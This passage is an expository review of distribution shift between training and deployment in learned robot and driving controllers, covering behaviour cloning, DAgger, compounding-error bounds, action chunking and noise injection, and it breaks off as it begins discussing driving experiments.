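# Distribution shift between training and deployment in learned controllers, and how scale changes the gap

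## What it means for a controller to leave its training data

A learned controller, which researchers usually call a policy, is a trained model that chooses the actions of a robot, a vehicle or a simulated agent. At each moment it takes in sensor readings and outputs the next action, such as a steering angle, a set of motor torques or a move in a game. Engineers train it on examples or by trial and error, then use it in conditions that the training only partly covered, where it generally performs worse. The training–deployment gap is the difference between its performance in training conditions and in deployment.

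Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, and OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of an online introduction to the field, gives the standard definitions. A state is a complete description of the world at one moment. An observation is the part of the state that reaches the controller. For a car, the state includes the grip of the road under each tyre, while the observation may be a single camera image. An action is what the controller does next, and the policy is the rule that picks it, either by a fixed calculation or by a draw from a set of probabilities. The horizon is the number of decisions in a task, so a one-minute drive with 25 steering decisions a second has a horizon of 1,500. Some tasks also have a reward, a number that scores each step, and the return is the sum of the rewards over the horizon.

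### Learning from demonstrations and learning from rewards

Behaviour cloning trains a controller by supervised learning to copy recorded expert actions. Codevilla, Santana and colleagues, in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, give the usual recipe. An expert drives, and a log stores each observation *o* together with the action *a* that the expert took. Training then looks for the model parameters θ that make this total as small as possible:

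total error = Σ ℓ(π(*o*; θ), *a*), summed over the log

Here π is the policy and ℓ is a penalty for differing from the expert. (Their version also takes a navigation command such as "take the next right", since a camera image of a junction does not show which way to go.) The method is popular because fleets of human-driven cars can supply the data and nobody has to run an untrained model on a road. But the sum covers only situations that the expert's driving produced, not those that the model's own driving will produce.

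In reinforcement learning there are no recorded answers to copy. The controller acts, collects rewards, and training adjusts it to raise the expected return:

*J*(π) = average of (*r*₀ + *r*₁ + … + *r*ₜ), over runs in which π itself acts

That average does include the controller's mistakes and their consequences. In *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, Santana (2025) distinguishes the two approaches by the role of the human expert, who judges the behaviour in reinforcement learning and demonstrates it in imitation. Codevilla and colleagues note that learning from rewards typically takes millions of trial-and-error runs in the target environment or a faithful simulation of it. Using a simulator adds another possible mismatch with the real world.

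### A car that drifts

A controller's outputs change its later inputs, so good results on held-out data, meaning examples that the engineers kept back from training, do not ensure that it will do as well in deployment. An image classifier's mistakes do not affect which photographs it receives next, so if it does well on held-out data, it will do about as well on further examples from the same source.

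A hypothetical lane-keeping car has a slight steering bias that moves it 3 centimetres sideways each second. When the car is centred, its wheels are 85 centimetres from the lane line. If the bias never changes, the car reaches the line after 28 seconds. But the controller may steer worse the further the car is from the centre, because few training images were taken there. If each centimetre of offset adds 0.1 centimetres per second of drift, the car reaches the line in about 13 seconds. If the controller has instead learnt to steer back, and each centimetre of offset takes away 0.1 centimetres per second, the car settles 30 centimetres off centre. The bias at the centre of the lane is the same in all three cases, and the outcomes differ because of how the controller responds to the offset it caused.

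Errors compound when small action errors lead a controller into unfamiliar states, where it makes larger ones. The change in situations that drives this is self-induced shift, which Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, call feedback-driven covariate shift. They point out that the feedback can also bypass the outside world, because many driving models take their own previous action as an input. In human driving, the previous action almost always predicts the current one, so a model trained on it learns, in effect, to repeat what it just did. If the model brakes by mistake, that input can then cause it to brake again.

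Dean Pomerleau encountered the problem in the late 1980s at Carnegie Mellon University, with a small neural network that steered a converted Chevrolet van. The first version, described in *ALVINN* (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network), learned from 1,200 computer-drawn road images. It chose a curve close to the right one for about 90% of new drawings, and drove the van at half a metre per second along a 400-metre path through a wood. Pomerleau wanted to train on real driving instead, but warned in the same paper that examples of accurate driving would not be enough, because the network would also need to see how to return to the middle of the road after a mistake.

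*Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (Pomerleau, 1991) describes a driving network that learned from a person's driving in under five minutes. A competent driver stays near the centre of the road, so the recordings contained no examples of recovering from a drift. Pomerleau used software to create them by shifting each camera image seven times to the left and seven times to the right, in steps of 25 centimetres. This turned each frame into fifteen, with views up to 1.75 metres off the driver's line. The software also corrected the driver's steering direction for each shift, so the network learned to steer back. After about 50 rounds of training, while the person drove at about 4 miles per hour, the network could drive by itself at up to 20 miles per hour, including on new stretches of road.

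Engineers still train controllers on manufactured recoveries, which can fix one mismatch with the road but introduce another. In *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (2025), Goff, Hogan and colleagues at the driver-assistance company comma.ai redrew recorded camera images as they would look from nearby positions, typically less than 4 metres away. The redrawn images had flaws that grew with the displacement, so the controller could infer the right correction from the flaws, a cue that doesn't exist on a real road. To counter this, the team added noise that limited how much information the image-processing part of the model could pass on.

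### Changes that come from the world

External shift is a change in the controller's surroundings or hardware that the controller did not cause, such as new places, objects or weather, or a different sensor. It also affected ALVINN. Pomerleau found that when the roads drawn for training were less curved than the test road, the network had trouble with sharp bends, even if the vehicle was well centred when it reached them.

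*A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma et al., 2022) classifies distribution shifts by how they affect the relation between inputs and correct answers. In covariate shift, the inputs change but the correct answer to each stays the same, as when a delivery drone trained on daytime images flies at night. In label shift, the frequency of each answer changes, as when a pedestrian detector is moved to a country with more pedestrians. In concept shift, the relation itself changes. The paper's example is a drone whose motors slowly wear out, which makes a learned model of its flight dangerously wrong. Concept shift seems the hardest for a controller to deal with, since the same observation now calls for a different action and may not show that anything has changed.

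Sinha and colleagues also observe that there is no agreed definition of "out-of-distribution" data, which is a problem for anyone designing a run-time alarm to detect it. A failure in deployment doesn't prove that a shift has occurred because, as they point out, a model can fail on a rare input even when training and deployment conditions match exactly, if its finite dataset held too few examples like it.

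In practice the two kinds of shift mix. A gust of wind that pushes the car half a metre sideways is external, but whether that offset then shrinks or grows depends on the controller. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a benchmark for robot arms, reflects part of this by separating changes present when a task begins from changes that arrive once the robot is moving. The later changes test recovery as well as recognition.

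One can test recovery separately by starting the controller out of position in a familiar environment. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026) proposes such a test in CARLA, a driving simulator. The car would start 1, 2 or 3 metres to either side of the lane centre, pointing straight or up to 30 degrees off. It would count as recovered if, within five seconds and without a collision, it got back to within half a metre and 5 degrees of the lane and stayed there for a second. A cloned controller had already been seen to leave the road, steer back and carry on, so drifting into states outside the demonstrations does not have to end in failure. However, there were too few of these observations to estimate how often the controller recovers.

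### Open-loop and closed-loop evaluation

Open-loop evaluation compares a controller's predicted actions with recorded ones and never lets it act. Closed-loop evaluation lets it act, in simulation or in the world, so its actions affect what it sees next. Open-loop tests are cheap, safe and exactly repeatable, and a company with a large archive of driving can run them overnight. But they leave out self-induced shift entirely, because, as *ChauffeurNet* (2018) notes for a driving model, the network "never sees its own predictions as input".

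In the drifting car example, if the recorded frames all come from a human who kept to the centre, the three versions of the controller get the same open-loop score, even though one drives indefinitely and another crosses the line in 13 seconds. The evaluator cannot fix this by checking what the human would have done from the car's new position, because the log has no entry for it. *Lao Siji* (2026), a project to train a driving model in reconstructed scenes, ran into this problem because, for a state the human never visited, the log describes a different position, time and phase of the surrounding traffic. *LaWanle* (2026) cites earlier work on nuPlan, a driving benchmark, in which open-loop and closed-loop scores ranked the same planners differently.

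Closed-loop tests also have limits. Simulator results depend on how accurately the simulator models roads, cameras and other drivers, and a physical trial covers only the locations tested. A good closed-loop score shows that the controller copes with its own errors in those conditions, but not how well it handles external shift.

### Four meanings of scale

People often claim that scale will close the gap, but "scale" can mean model size (the number of adjustable parameters), the amount of data, the variety of data, or training compute (the total calculation used in training). These often increase together, which makes it hard to tell which one caused an improvement, but they can also change separately. Pomerleau noticed that a long straight stretch of road gave ALVINN many extra images but made it worse, because the network lost its ability to take curves. ALVINN's shifted images added variety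 without extra driving. Codevilla and colleagues raise the same concern about modern driving logs, which consist mostly of a few simple behaviours, and warn that performance can fall if the amount of data grows faster than its variety.

Where researchers measure the effect of scale, they often fit a power law, a relation in which error falls by a fixed factor each time data, model size or compute is multiplied by a fixed factor. With a floor added, it reads

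error = *a* × *N*^(−*b*) + *c*

*N* is the quantity being scaled, *a* sets the starting level, *b* sets the speed of improvement, and *c* is the part of the error that no increase in *N* removes. Halving the removable error takes four times the data when *b* = 0.5 and about a thousand times the data when *b* = 0.1.

A curve fitted on familiar conditions does not necessarily predict performance under unfamiliar ones, which may have their own *a*, *b* and *c*. If the floor is higher under shifted conditions, some gap remains at any scale. The largest robot controllers give reason to take this possibility seriously. Many are vision-language-action models, which build on a pretrained model of images and text and output actions. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes them as still highly sensitive to an object's shape and position, to lighting and to the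 wording of an instruction. It argues that whatever the scale or variety of the training data, a deployed robot will eventually meet a situation it handles badly. That is surely right, but it leaves open whether failures occur every ten minutes or every ten years, which makes a large difference to the product.

### Three measures of the gap

Even with good closed-loop numbers in hand, there is more than one way to state the gap. Points lost is the success rate under familiar conditions minus the success rate under shifted ones. Retention is the shifted rate divided by the familiar rate. The ratio of failure rates divides the share of failures under shifted conditions by the share under familiar ones. Consider two invented controllers on the same task:

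| | Small controller | Large controller |
|---|---|---|
| Success, familiar conditions | 60% | 95% |
| Success, shifted conditions | 30% | 60% |
| Points lost | 30 | 35 |
| Retention | 50% | 63% |
| Ratio of failure rates | 1.75 | 8 |

Which controller has the wider gap depends on the measure. When conditions change, the large controller's success rate falls by slightly more percentage points than the small one's (35 against 30), but it keeps a larger share of its original success rate (63% against 50%). Its failure rate grows far more in relative terms, rising eightfold from 5% to 40%, while the small controller's rises 1.75-fold from 40% to 70%. The large controller is still the better choice because it succeeds twice as often in deployment.

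All three measures are valid, but each can mislead. Points lost can make weak controllers look robust, because one that succeeds 20% of the time cannot lose more than 20 points, and one that always fails has no gap. Retention doesn't show how common failures were before the shift. The failure ratio matters most to someone who tested in the laboratory and planned for 5% failures, but it becomes unstable as the failure rate in familiar conditions approaches zero. In 20 trials, 5% is a single failure, and one more would cut the large controller's ratio from 8 to 4.

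Whether the gap appears to shrink with scale can also depend on the measure. Suppose error follows a power law in *N* with the same exponent and no floor under both training and shifted conditions, but is always four times as high under the shifted ones. As *N* grows, points lost approach zero and retention approaches 100%, while the failure ratio stays at four.

How much a shift lowers a controller's success rate depends on the task's horizon, the number of decisions it requires. Suppose a controller has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a fatal error at each decision, which rises to 1 in 1,000 under shifted conditions, and assume for simplicity that the errors are independent. The shift lowers its success rate from 99% to 86% on a task of 150 decisions, and from 86% to 22% on a task of 1,500.

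## What proofs say about errors that build on themselves

The calculation above assumed that the chance of a fatal error was the same at every decision, but when errors compound, each mistake raises that chance. Theorists have tried to bound how badly a controller can perform in deployment, given its error on the expert's data. Some of their bounds don't depend on the horizon at all, while others grow exponentially with it. Much of the difference comes from whether actions are discrete, like button presses, or continuous, like steering angles, and from whether the demonstrations include what the expert does when slightly off course.

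### The quadratic bound

The best-known result comes from *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010). Suppose a task lasts *T* steps and each step receives a penalty between 0 and 1, such as 1 for each step a car spends off the road. Let *e* be the chance that the controller picks a different action from the expert, averaged over the states the expert visits.

1. Until it first disagrees with the expert, the controller passes through the same states as the expert, so its error rates on the expert's data still apply.
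2. If *e*ₜ is the error rate at step *t*, the chance that the first disagreement comes at step *t* is at most *e*ₜ.
3. Training gives no information about what happens after that, so the proof assumes the worst, a cost of 1 at that step and at every later one. That makes *T* − *t* + 1 steps, which is never more than *T*.
4. The error rates *e*ₜ add up to *Te*. Multiplying each by its worst-case cost and adding gives

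excess cost ≤ Σ *e*ₜ(*T* − *t* + 1) ≤ *T* × *Te* = *T*²*e*

With *e* = 0.001 and *T* = 1,000, the controller copies the expert correctly 99.9% of the time, yet the bound is 1,000² × 0.001 = 1,000. This is the same as failing at every step, so the bound is vacuous, partly because the algebra makes it looser than it needs to be. If errors are independent and the controller never recovers from one, 63% of runs contain an error and an average of 368 steps per run fail. That is still a terrible result for a controller with 99.9% accuracy. Bringing the bound down to 1% of the worst case would take an error rate of 1 in 100,000.

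No general bound can avoid the quadratic growth. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts a sequence one item at a time, using the previous item as input. That input is always correct in training, but in use it is the program's own last answer, so a wrong answer causes errors in the ones that follow. At the same error rate and length, their formula gives an average of 284 mistakes, compared with one for a program that always received correct inputs.

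These examples are worst cases, in which a mistake has lasting consequences. The lane-keeping car that learnt to steer back does far better than *T*²*e*, but the proof doesn't account for its ability to recover.

### DAgger: labels for the controller's own states

Ross and colleagues replaced the quadratic bound with a linear one by changing where the training data come from. Their method, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), first trains a controller by ordinary cloning. The controller then runs, and the expert labels each state it reaches with the action the expert would have taken. These labeled states join the earlier data, a new controller trains on all of it, and the cycle repeats. In some versions the expert also takes the controls for part of each early run, because the first controllers tend to end up in states that a better one would never reach.

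The proof imagines a run in which the controller acts for a while and then hands over to the expert. Moving the handover one step later changes only one action, taken in a state the controller itself reached. Let *e* now be the controller's error rate on its own states, and let *u* be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost when the expert takes over straight afterwards. Each delay then adds at most *ue*, and delaying the handover through all *T* steps gives

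excess cost ≤ *uTe*

If the expert can undo any mistake for a cost of 5, a controller with *e* = 0.001 and *T* = 1,000 has an excess cost of at most 5, compared with the earlier bound of 1,000. But if a wrong action sends the car over a cliff, *u* is as large as *T* and the bound is quadratic again. DAgger teaches the controller to recover from mistakes, so it can only help where recovery is possible.

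The guarantee also requires many expert labels. With a fixed number of runs per round, the proof requires a number of runs that grows as *T*². Each run has *T* states to label, so a horizon of 1,000 implies roughly a billion labels, ignoring constants. Ross and colleagues suggest that a sharper analysis might need runs only in proportion to *T*, apart from logarithmic factors, which would reduce the total to about a million labels. The guarantee also depends on some controller in the chosen class copying the expert well across all the pooled states, which a small model may be unable to do.

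In practice the method needed far less. Ross and colleagues trained a simple linear controller to steer in Super Tux Kart, a racing game, on a floating track that the kart could fall off. A person supplied the correct steering. Each round added one lap, or about 1,000 labelled images, and after 15 rounds the kart no longer fell. An earlier iterative method by Ross and Bagnell still fell about twice a lap after 20 rounds. Plain cloning did not improve as the expert drove more laps, because the laps were nearly identical and contained no recoveries from mistakes.

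They found the same with Super Mario Bros. The cloned controller often got stuck against obstacles because the expert always jumped well before reaching them, so the data never showed Mario standing right next to one. Extra demonstrations made no difference. With 5,000 new labels in each of 20 rounds, DAgger got Mario about 3,000 units along stages that averaged about 4,200 to 4,300. The expert in this game was a planning program with access to the game's internal state, so it could label all 100,000 frames automatically. A person would find that tedious, and would also have to judge the right action for a vehicle they weren't steering.

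### When the horizon drops out

In 2024 Dylan Foster, Adam Block and Dipendra Misra showed that plain cloning can avoid the penalty for long tasks without further help from the expert if it trains with log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the controller assigned to the expert's action. Its sum over a demonstration is minus the logarithm of the probability that the controller would match the expert from start to finish. Training with log loss therefore fits whole trajectories, and the theory also measures error on whole trajectories.

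The measure is the squared Hellinger distance. If *P*(τ) is the probability that the expert produces trajectory τ and *Q*(τ) the probability that the controller does,

*D*² = Σ (√*P*(τ) − √*Q*(τ))²

summed over all trajectories. It is 0 when the two behave identically and 2 when they have no trajectory in common. Let Π be the set of controllers that training can choose from, |Π| their number and *n* the number of demonstrations. With probability at least 1 − δ, the controller with the lowest log loss satisfies

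*D*² ≤ 2 log(|Π|/δ) / *n*

A controller at distance *D* from the expert has a chance of at most (1 − *D*²/2)ⁿ of fitting *n* demonstrations as well as the expert's policy does, which is below exp(−*nD*²/2). Summing this exponential bound over all |Π| candidates and setting the total equal to δ gives the formula.

If the expert always takes the same action in the same state, the probability that the controller ever departs from the expert's choices is at most *D*². (If *q* is the probability of matching the expert along a given trajectory, then 1 − *q* ≤ 2(1 − √*q*), and the average of the right-hand side is *D*².) So if the total cost of a run is at most *R*, the excess cost is at most 2*R* log(|Π|/δ)/*n*, which does not include the horizon. With a million candidate controllers, 1,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.01, the excess is below 4% of *R*, whether a demonstration lasts 50 steps or 5,000.

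Several conditions have to hold for this:

- The expert's own policy must be among the candidates.
- The maximum cost *R* must not grow with the horizon, as it does if every step can cost 1.
- The controller must use the same rule throughout. If it learns a separate rule for each step, log |Π| grows in proportion to *T* and the horizon returns.
- The expert must be deterministic. For one that sometimes varies its actions, the error falls more slowly, as 1/√*n* instead of 1/*n*, according to the rates that *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) gives for this work.

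This result is consistent with the quadratic bound. Both bounds multiply a maximum cost by the chance of ever departing from the expert. In the quadratic bound, *T*²*e*, the maximum cost is *T* and that chance is at most *Te*. Ross and Bagnell hold the error per step fixed as tasks get longer, so the chance of a mistake somewhere in the run rises. Foster, Block and Misra hold the number of demonstrations fixed, and longer demonstrations contain more labels, which can reduce the error per step.

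The |Π| term makes the bound a poor guide to the effects of scale. A network with a million parameters, each stored in 16 bits, has 2 to the power of 16 million possible settings, so log |Π| is about 11 million. The bound on excess cost then stays above the worst case until there are about 22 million demonstrations, and doubling the size of the network doubles that number. Larger networks often do better in practice, and the bound cannot explain why. A larger class is more likely to contain a policy close to the expert's, but the theorem already assumes that the class contains one, so the bound does not reflect this advantage.

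### Why continuous actions are harder

Both the quadratic and the horizon-free results depend on matching the expert's action exactly. This makes sense for a button press but little sense for a steering angle, where 2.001 degrees counts as an error if the expert chose 2. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) show that a learner can estimate a function of limited slope to within about 1/*n* from *n* exact samples and still have an exact-match error rate of 100%, which means *e* = 1 in the quadratic bound.

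Small errors might still be harmless if the physical system damps them out. Simchowitz and colleagues therefore assume a strong form of stability. Take two runs of the same system, with states *x* and *x*′ and actions *a* and *a*′. For some constants *C* ≥ 1 and ρ between 0 and 1, the distance between them must satisfy

|*x*ₜ₊₁ − *x*′ₜ₊₁| ≤ *C*ρ^*t* |*x*₁ − *x*′₁| + *C* Σ ρ^(*t*−*i*) |*a*ᵢ − *a*′ᵢ|

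The effect of any disturbance shrinks by a factor of ρ per step. With *C* = 1 and ρ = 0.9, a constant error in the action shifts the state by at most ten times that error, however long the run lasts. In an unstable system whose state doubles at every step before the action is added, the same error shifts the state by 1,023 times its size after ten steps.

They require this stability both of the system when the actions are fixed in advance (open-loop stability) and of the system when the expert is reacting to it (closed-loop stability). A good copy of the expert can still be unsafe under these conditions, because neither covers the system when the *copy* is reacting to it.

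### Two systems the data cannot tell apart

The proof uses a pair of systems with two coordinates each, which one can think of as a sideways offset *x* and a second quantity *y*. The actions *u* and *v* add to them directly. For one setting of the free parameter in the proof, the systems are:

| | Next *x* | Next *y* |
|---|---|---|
| System A | 1.4*x* + 0.6*y* + *u* | −0.6*x* + 0.2*y* + *v* |
| System B | −0.9*x* + 0.6*y* + *u* | 0.2*y* + *v* |

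With no action, both systems settle to zero. System A does so despite the factor of 1.4, because a positive *x* pushes *y* down and the lower *y* then pulls *x* back.

Suppose every demonstration in this region starts with *x* = 0. In both systems the expert applies *u* = −0.6*y* and *v* = 0, which keeps *x* at zero while *y* shrinks by a factor of five at each step. The two systems produce identical recordings, so no number of recordings is enough to determine which system the learner has. The recordings also don't show what the expert would do if *x* were not zero.

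Close to zero, a smooth controller that copies the expert on this data behaves like *u* = *gx* − 0.6*y*, where the learner has to guess *g*. The −0.6*y* cancels the pull that kept System A stable. Each step now multiplies the offset by 1.4 + *g* in System A and by *g* − 0.9 in System B. System A is stable only if *g* is between −2.4 and −0.4, and System B only if *g* is between −0.1 and 1.9, so no *g* stabilizes both. The best compromise, *g* = −0.25, makes the offset grow by 15% per step in either system, or about 1,000-fold in 50 steps.

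A learner could copy a purely linear expert perfectly and never produce the first offset, so Simchowitz and colleagues add another region of states, where the expert follows a complicated curve that the learner can only approximate from *n* demonstrations. Half the runs start in this region. The learner's small error there pushes the state in the direction that no demonstration covers.

Under the resulting theorem, some learner can reduce the error on the expert's data to order ε, where ε shrinks as a power of *n*. But every learner that returns a "simple" controller has a deployed error of at least a constant times 1.05^*T* × ε on one of the systems, up to a ceiling. A simple controller is smooth, depends only on the current state, and has the same randomness, if any, in every state. The error has a ceiling because a controller can avoid the instability by departing from the expert's data,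 though this also adds error. For unstable systems, the factor is 2^*T* and the bound applies to every controller, simple or not, so no method that learns only from the expert's recordings can avoid the exponential growth. This version requires a state with enough dimensions, about 61 for a horizon of 1,000.

The theorem covers behaviour cloning, methods that infer the expert's goals, and reinforcement learning on recorded data, so switching between them does not help as long as the learner cannot experiment on the system. Knowing the physics would help, because one could then search only among controllers that keep the real system stable.

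Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie's slides, *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning (when the action space is continuous)*, put the lower bound in a form that makes the cost in data easy to see:

deployed error ≥ constant × min{1, 2^*T* *n*^(−*k*)}

Here *k* is the rate at which the training error falls with data. With *k* = 1, the growing part is 2^*T*/*n*, so *n* must double to hold it fixed each time *T* rises by one, and ten more steps take 1,024 times as many demonstrations. The slides apply this form to stable systems as well, but the paper proves only the slower growth of 1.05^*T* for those. At that rate, with *k* = 1, each extra step takes 5% more data, and the requirement doubles about every 14 steps. Even so, a one-minute drive with 1,500 decisions would multiply the data by more than 10^31.

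This result is the worst case over systems designed to be hard, so it does not predict how real cars will perform. People do train controllers that drive for more than a minute. But the theorem shows that a stable machine, a steady expert and a low training error are not enough in general to guarantee good performance.

### Ways round the lower bound

Simchowitz and colleagues also show how to defeat their own construction, using a one-dimensional version of the problem. At each step, the offset *x* is multiplied by either 1.5 or −1.5, and the controller can add any action but isn't given the sign. A smooth controller again behaves like *gx* near zero, and for any *g*, one of the two signs makes the offset grow by a factor of at least 1.5 per step.

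A controller with a memory can do much better. It acts once, observes how the offset responded, works out the sign and cancels the offset exactly. A controller with only a clock can also cancel the offset, by playing −1.5*x* on one step and +1.5*x* on the next. One of the two actions must work, though in the worse case the offset triples first.

Randomness also works if it depends on the state. Suppose the controller tosses a coin at every step to choose between −1.5*x* and +1.5*x*. Half of the remaining runs reach zero at each step, so after ten steps only 1 in 1,024 is still off course. The offset in those runs has tripled at every step, so the average offset over all runs still grows by a factor of 1.5 per step. But there is a limit to how badly a run can fail, and with a capped cost function, a few enormous offsets matter much less. Adding the same noise in every state does not have this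 effect, because it leaves the controller's average response unchanged.

A controller can also work without memory or randomness if it is non-smooth. It divides the distances from zero into bands and alternates between responses of −1.5*x* and +1.5*x* from one band to the next. If the sign is wrong in one band, the offset grows until it enters the next band, where the sign is right. The bands get narrower towards zero, so the response changes abruptly there.

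These tricks work on the constructions they were designed for, but the theorem for unstable systems in many dimensions shows that they all fail there. Changing the data is more dependable. If the expert's states at each step after the first spread smoothly over a region instead of lying on a thin line, the deployed error of plain cloning with a smooth controller is at most a constant times *T* times the training error, plus a small term for the thinly covered edges. This bound requires the training error to be small already, but the system needs to be stable only when the expert is in control. In the two-system example, spread-out data would include states with *x* slightly above or below zero, and the expert's reaction there would reveal the value of *g*.

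Simchowitz and colleagues ran several common methods on a simulated version of their stable construction and measured how far the state strayed in the direction where the expert stays at zero. For plain cloning with a squared-error loss, the deployed error rose during training while the error on held-out expert data fell, so anyone relying on open-loop evaluation would have thought the policy was improving when it was getting worse. Diffusion Policy, which generates an action by starting from random noise and refining it in stages, did better, presumably because its randomness can vary with the state. It did better still when it executed actions in blocks of four or eight.

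Surprisingly, purely random actions led to smaller deviations over long runs than any learned controller, including both the cloning and diffusion controllers. Random actions caused larger errors at first, but the system's own stability kept those errors from accumulating. This doesn't make random actions a good controller, since the measure doesn't cover whether they accomplish anything useful. It does confirm that the errors accumulated because of how the learned controllers reacted, not because the system was unstable.

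### Action chunking

Robot arms often use action chunking, which means executing a block of actions without looking at the state in between. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) sets out the usual argument for it, that fewer decisions per task leave fewer opportunities for errors to compound. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) give a different reason in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*. If the system is open-loop stable, deviations shrink by themselves while a chunk runs, because the controller cannot react to them and make them worse.

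For example, suppose each new decision can enlarge a deviation fivefold, and the system then shrinks it by 10% per step. If the controller makes a decision at every step, deviations can grow by a factor of 4.5 each time. If it decides once per 16-step chunk, they shrink to about 0.93 of their size over each chunk (5 × 0.9^16 ≈ 0.93). The chunk length needed grows only with the logarithm of the enlargement, so a controller that enlarges deviations 50-fold instead of fivefold needs about 22 more steps per chunk.

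Zhang and colleagues prove that with long enough chunks, the deployed error is at most a constant times the training error, whatever the horizon. They assume that the real system is open-loop stable, that the controller's output changes by a limited amount for a given change in its input, and that the learned chunks correspond to a policy that would be stable in some model of the system, even an inaccurate one. Training does not automatically satisfy the last condition, and they list ways of enforcing it as future work.

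They tested the idea on a simulated robot arm that has to hang up a tool, a task in the robomimic benchmark. The controllers learned from 100 demonstrations by another trained controller and had access to the full state, so chunking could not have helped merely by making up for missing information. Success depended on how many predicted actions the arm executed before the controller observed the state again, not on how many it predicted. Executing somewhat longer chunks sharply raised the success rate. On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner that is not open-loop stable, chunking severely hurt performance.

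The arm and the runner differ in the layer beneath the learned controller. In many arms, the learned controller outputs a target position, and a fast conventional controller drives the motors towards it. Zhang and colleagues argue that this lower layer supplies the stability that chunking relies on. The strength with which it pulls towards the target, called the gain, may therefore matter too. *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control* (2026) analyses how the gain affects the growth of cloning errors.

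*Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) is less favourable to chunking. For smooth deterministic systems in general, it finds that chunks of *m* steps reduce the worst-case growth in error over *T* steps from 2^*T* to about (*m* + 1)^(*T*/*m*). Over 80 steps, chunks of eight reduce the factor from 10^24 to 3.5 billion, which is still too large to be a useful guarantee. A matching lower bound shows that chunking cannot do better in this setting. A controller that chooses a new action at every step, but bases it on an older state, gets the same reduction. The benefit in this setting therefore comes from responding late to one's own errors, which does not require chunks. Zhang and colleagues' much stronger result depends on the system's stability, which is worth checking before relying on that result.

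Another approach is to round continuous actions to a finite set, which makes log loss and exact matching usable again. Simchowitz and colleagues warn that the rounding error can itself compound exponentially. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* analyzes this approach, including how to control the rounding error.

### Noise while the expert acts

When the system is not open-loop stable, the lower bound can be avoided only by changing the data. Zhang and colleagues study a simple way to do this. While the expert controls the machine, software adds a small random disturbance to each action before it takes effect, and the expert then has to correct the result. The log stores the action the expert intended, without the noise, so the controller learns the corrections and not the disturbances. Pomerleau's shifted images taught ALVINN similar corrections, but these were computed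 rather than made by an expert.

If half the runs are noisy and half are clean, the theorem gives

deployed error ≤ constant × (*T*/σ²) × training error

where σ is the size of the noise and both errors are squared distances. Growth with the horizon is linear, with no exponential term. The expert has to be able to stabilise the system, and the system, the expert and the learned controller all have to be smooth. The noise also has to stay below a limit set by that smoothness. Within the limit more is better, as halving σ makes the bound four times as large.

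Random noise is enough, even though a robot's state can move in many directions, because the noise affects the state only through the controller's actions, just as the controller's errors do. The noise therefore pushes the state mostly in the same directions as the errors will, and furthest where the system amplifies them most. It provides little coverage of directions that barely respond to the actions, but little is needed there because the errors barely move the state in those directions either.

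The clean runs matter because the disturbances shift the average path slightly, and a controller trained only on noisy runs may never learn the undisturbed path accurately. On HalfCheetah, Zhang and colleagues found that large noise improved performance when the log stored the intended actions and ruined it when the log stored the noisy actions. The proportion of clean runs made little difference once there were enough noisy runs. Noise injection did about as well as DAgger, although it collected all its data in one round and never ran the learned controller. On a simulated humanoid, it was more reliable than DAgger, whose early controllers performed so badly that their runs could be poor training data.

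This is a good result for a method with one adjustable number, but the experiments used simulated bodies, with trained controllers as experts. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that random disturbances may be unwelcome in highly dexterous work. A robot threading a needle or a car in traffic has little room for deliberate mistakes. The proof also assumes smoothness, but motion changes abruptly when a gripper touches an object.

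### What the proofs imply for scale

In most of these results, deployed error is training error times a multiplier. For a controller that keeps the real system stable, Simchowitz and colleagues show that the multiplier is at most *C*(2 + *L*)/(1 − ρ), where *L* limits how steeply the controller responds to the state. With *C* = *L* = 1 and ρ = 0.9, this bound is 30 for any horizon. For a controller that destabilises the system, the multiplier can grow exponentially with the horizon.

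More data of the same kind lowers the training error but may not change the multiplier. In the two-system example, another million demonstrations with *x* = 0 would shrink the first sideways error but add no information about *g*. In practice, the kart kept falling off however many laps the expert drove. Broader data can change the multiplier. Over 300 steps, a multiplier of 1.05^*T* reaches about 2.3 million, while one that grows linearly increases only 300-fold, though the constants in front differ.

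Here, however, "broader" means only that the data includes the expert's responses to small departures from its usual path. A company could record perfect driving in a hundred more cities and add almost none of these responses. Such recordings may well help with external shift, but these theorems apply only when the world stays the same between training and deployment. A change in the world requires the more general divergence bounds used before deployment.

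None of these theorems shows that training a larger network on the same demonstrations will produce a stable controller. Larger networks can represent the sharp, random or history-dependent behaviour that the lower bound for stable systems does not cover, and they may copy the expert more closely across the varied states that DAgger collects. But if the controller is unstable, prediction error can keep falling with scale while performance in deployment stays flat or gets worse. Driving experiments have tested this possibility directly.

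## Driving experiments that compare prediction error with driving performance

To see whether open-loop and closed-loop scores improve together, researchers can train a series of driving controllers and test each one both ways. In a 2025 NVIDIA study, the controllers kept getting better at predicting human driving long after they stopped getting better at staying on a simulated road. In the same year, a Waymo team found that both scores improved with scale. Nobody has fully explained why the results differ, but some possible explanations now look weak.

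### Steering error as a guide to driving

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, trained 45 steering networks in the CARLA simulator. They varied the cameras, the network's depth, the loss function and the amount of data, from 12 minutes of driving to 80 hours. The networks controlled only the steering, and an automated expert controlled the throttle and brake. Each network attempted 25 trips in a town and weather it had not trained on. The researchers then compared its success rate with its squared steering error on recordings from the same conditions.

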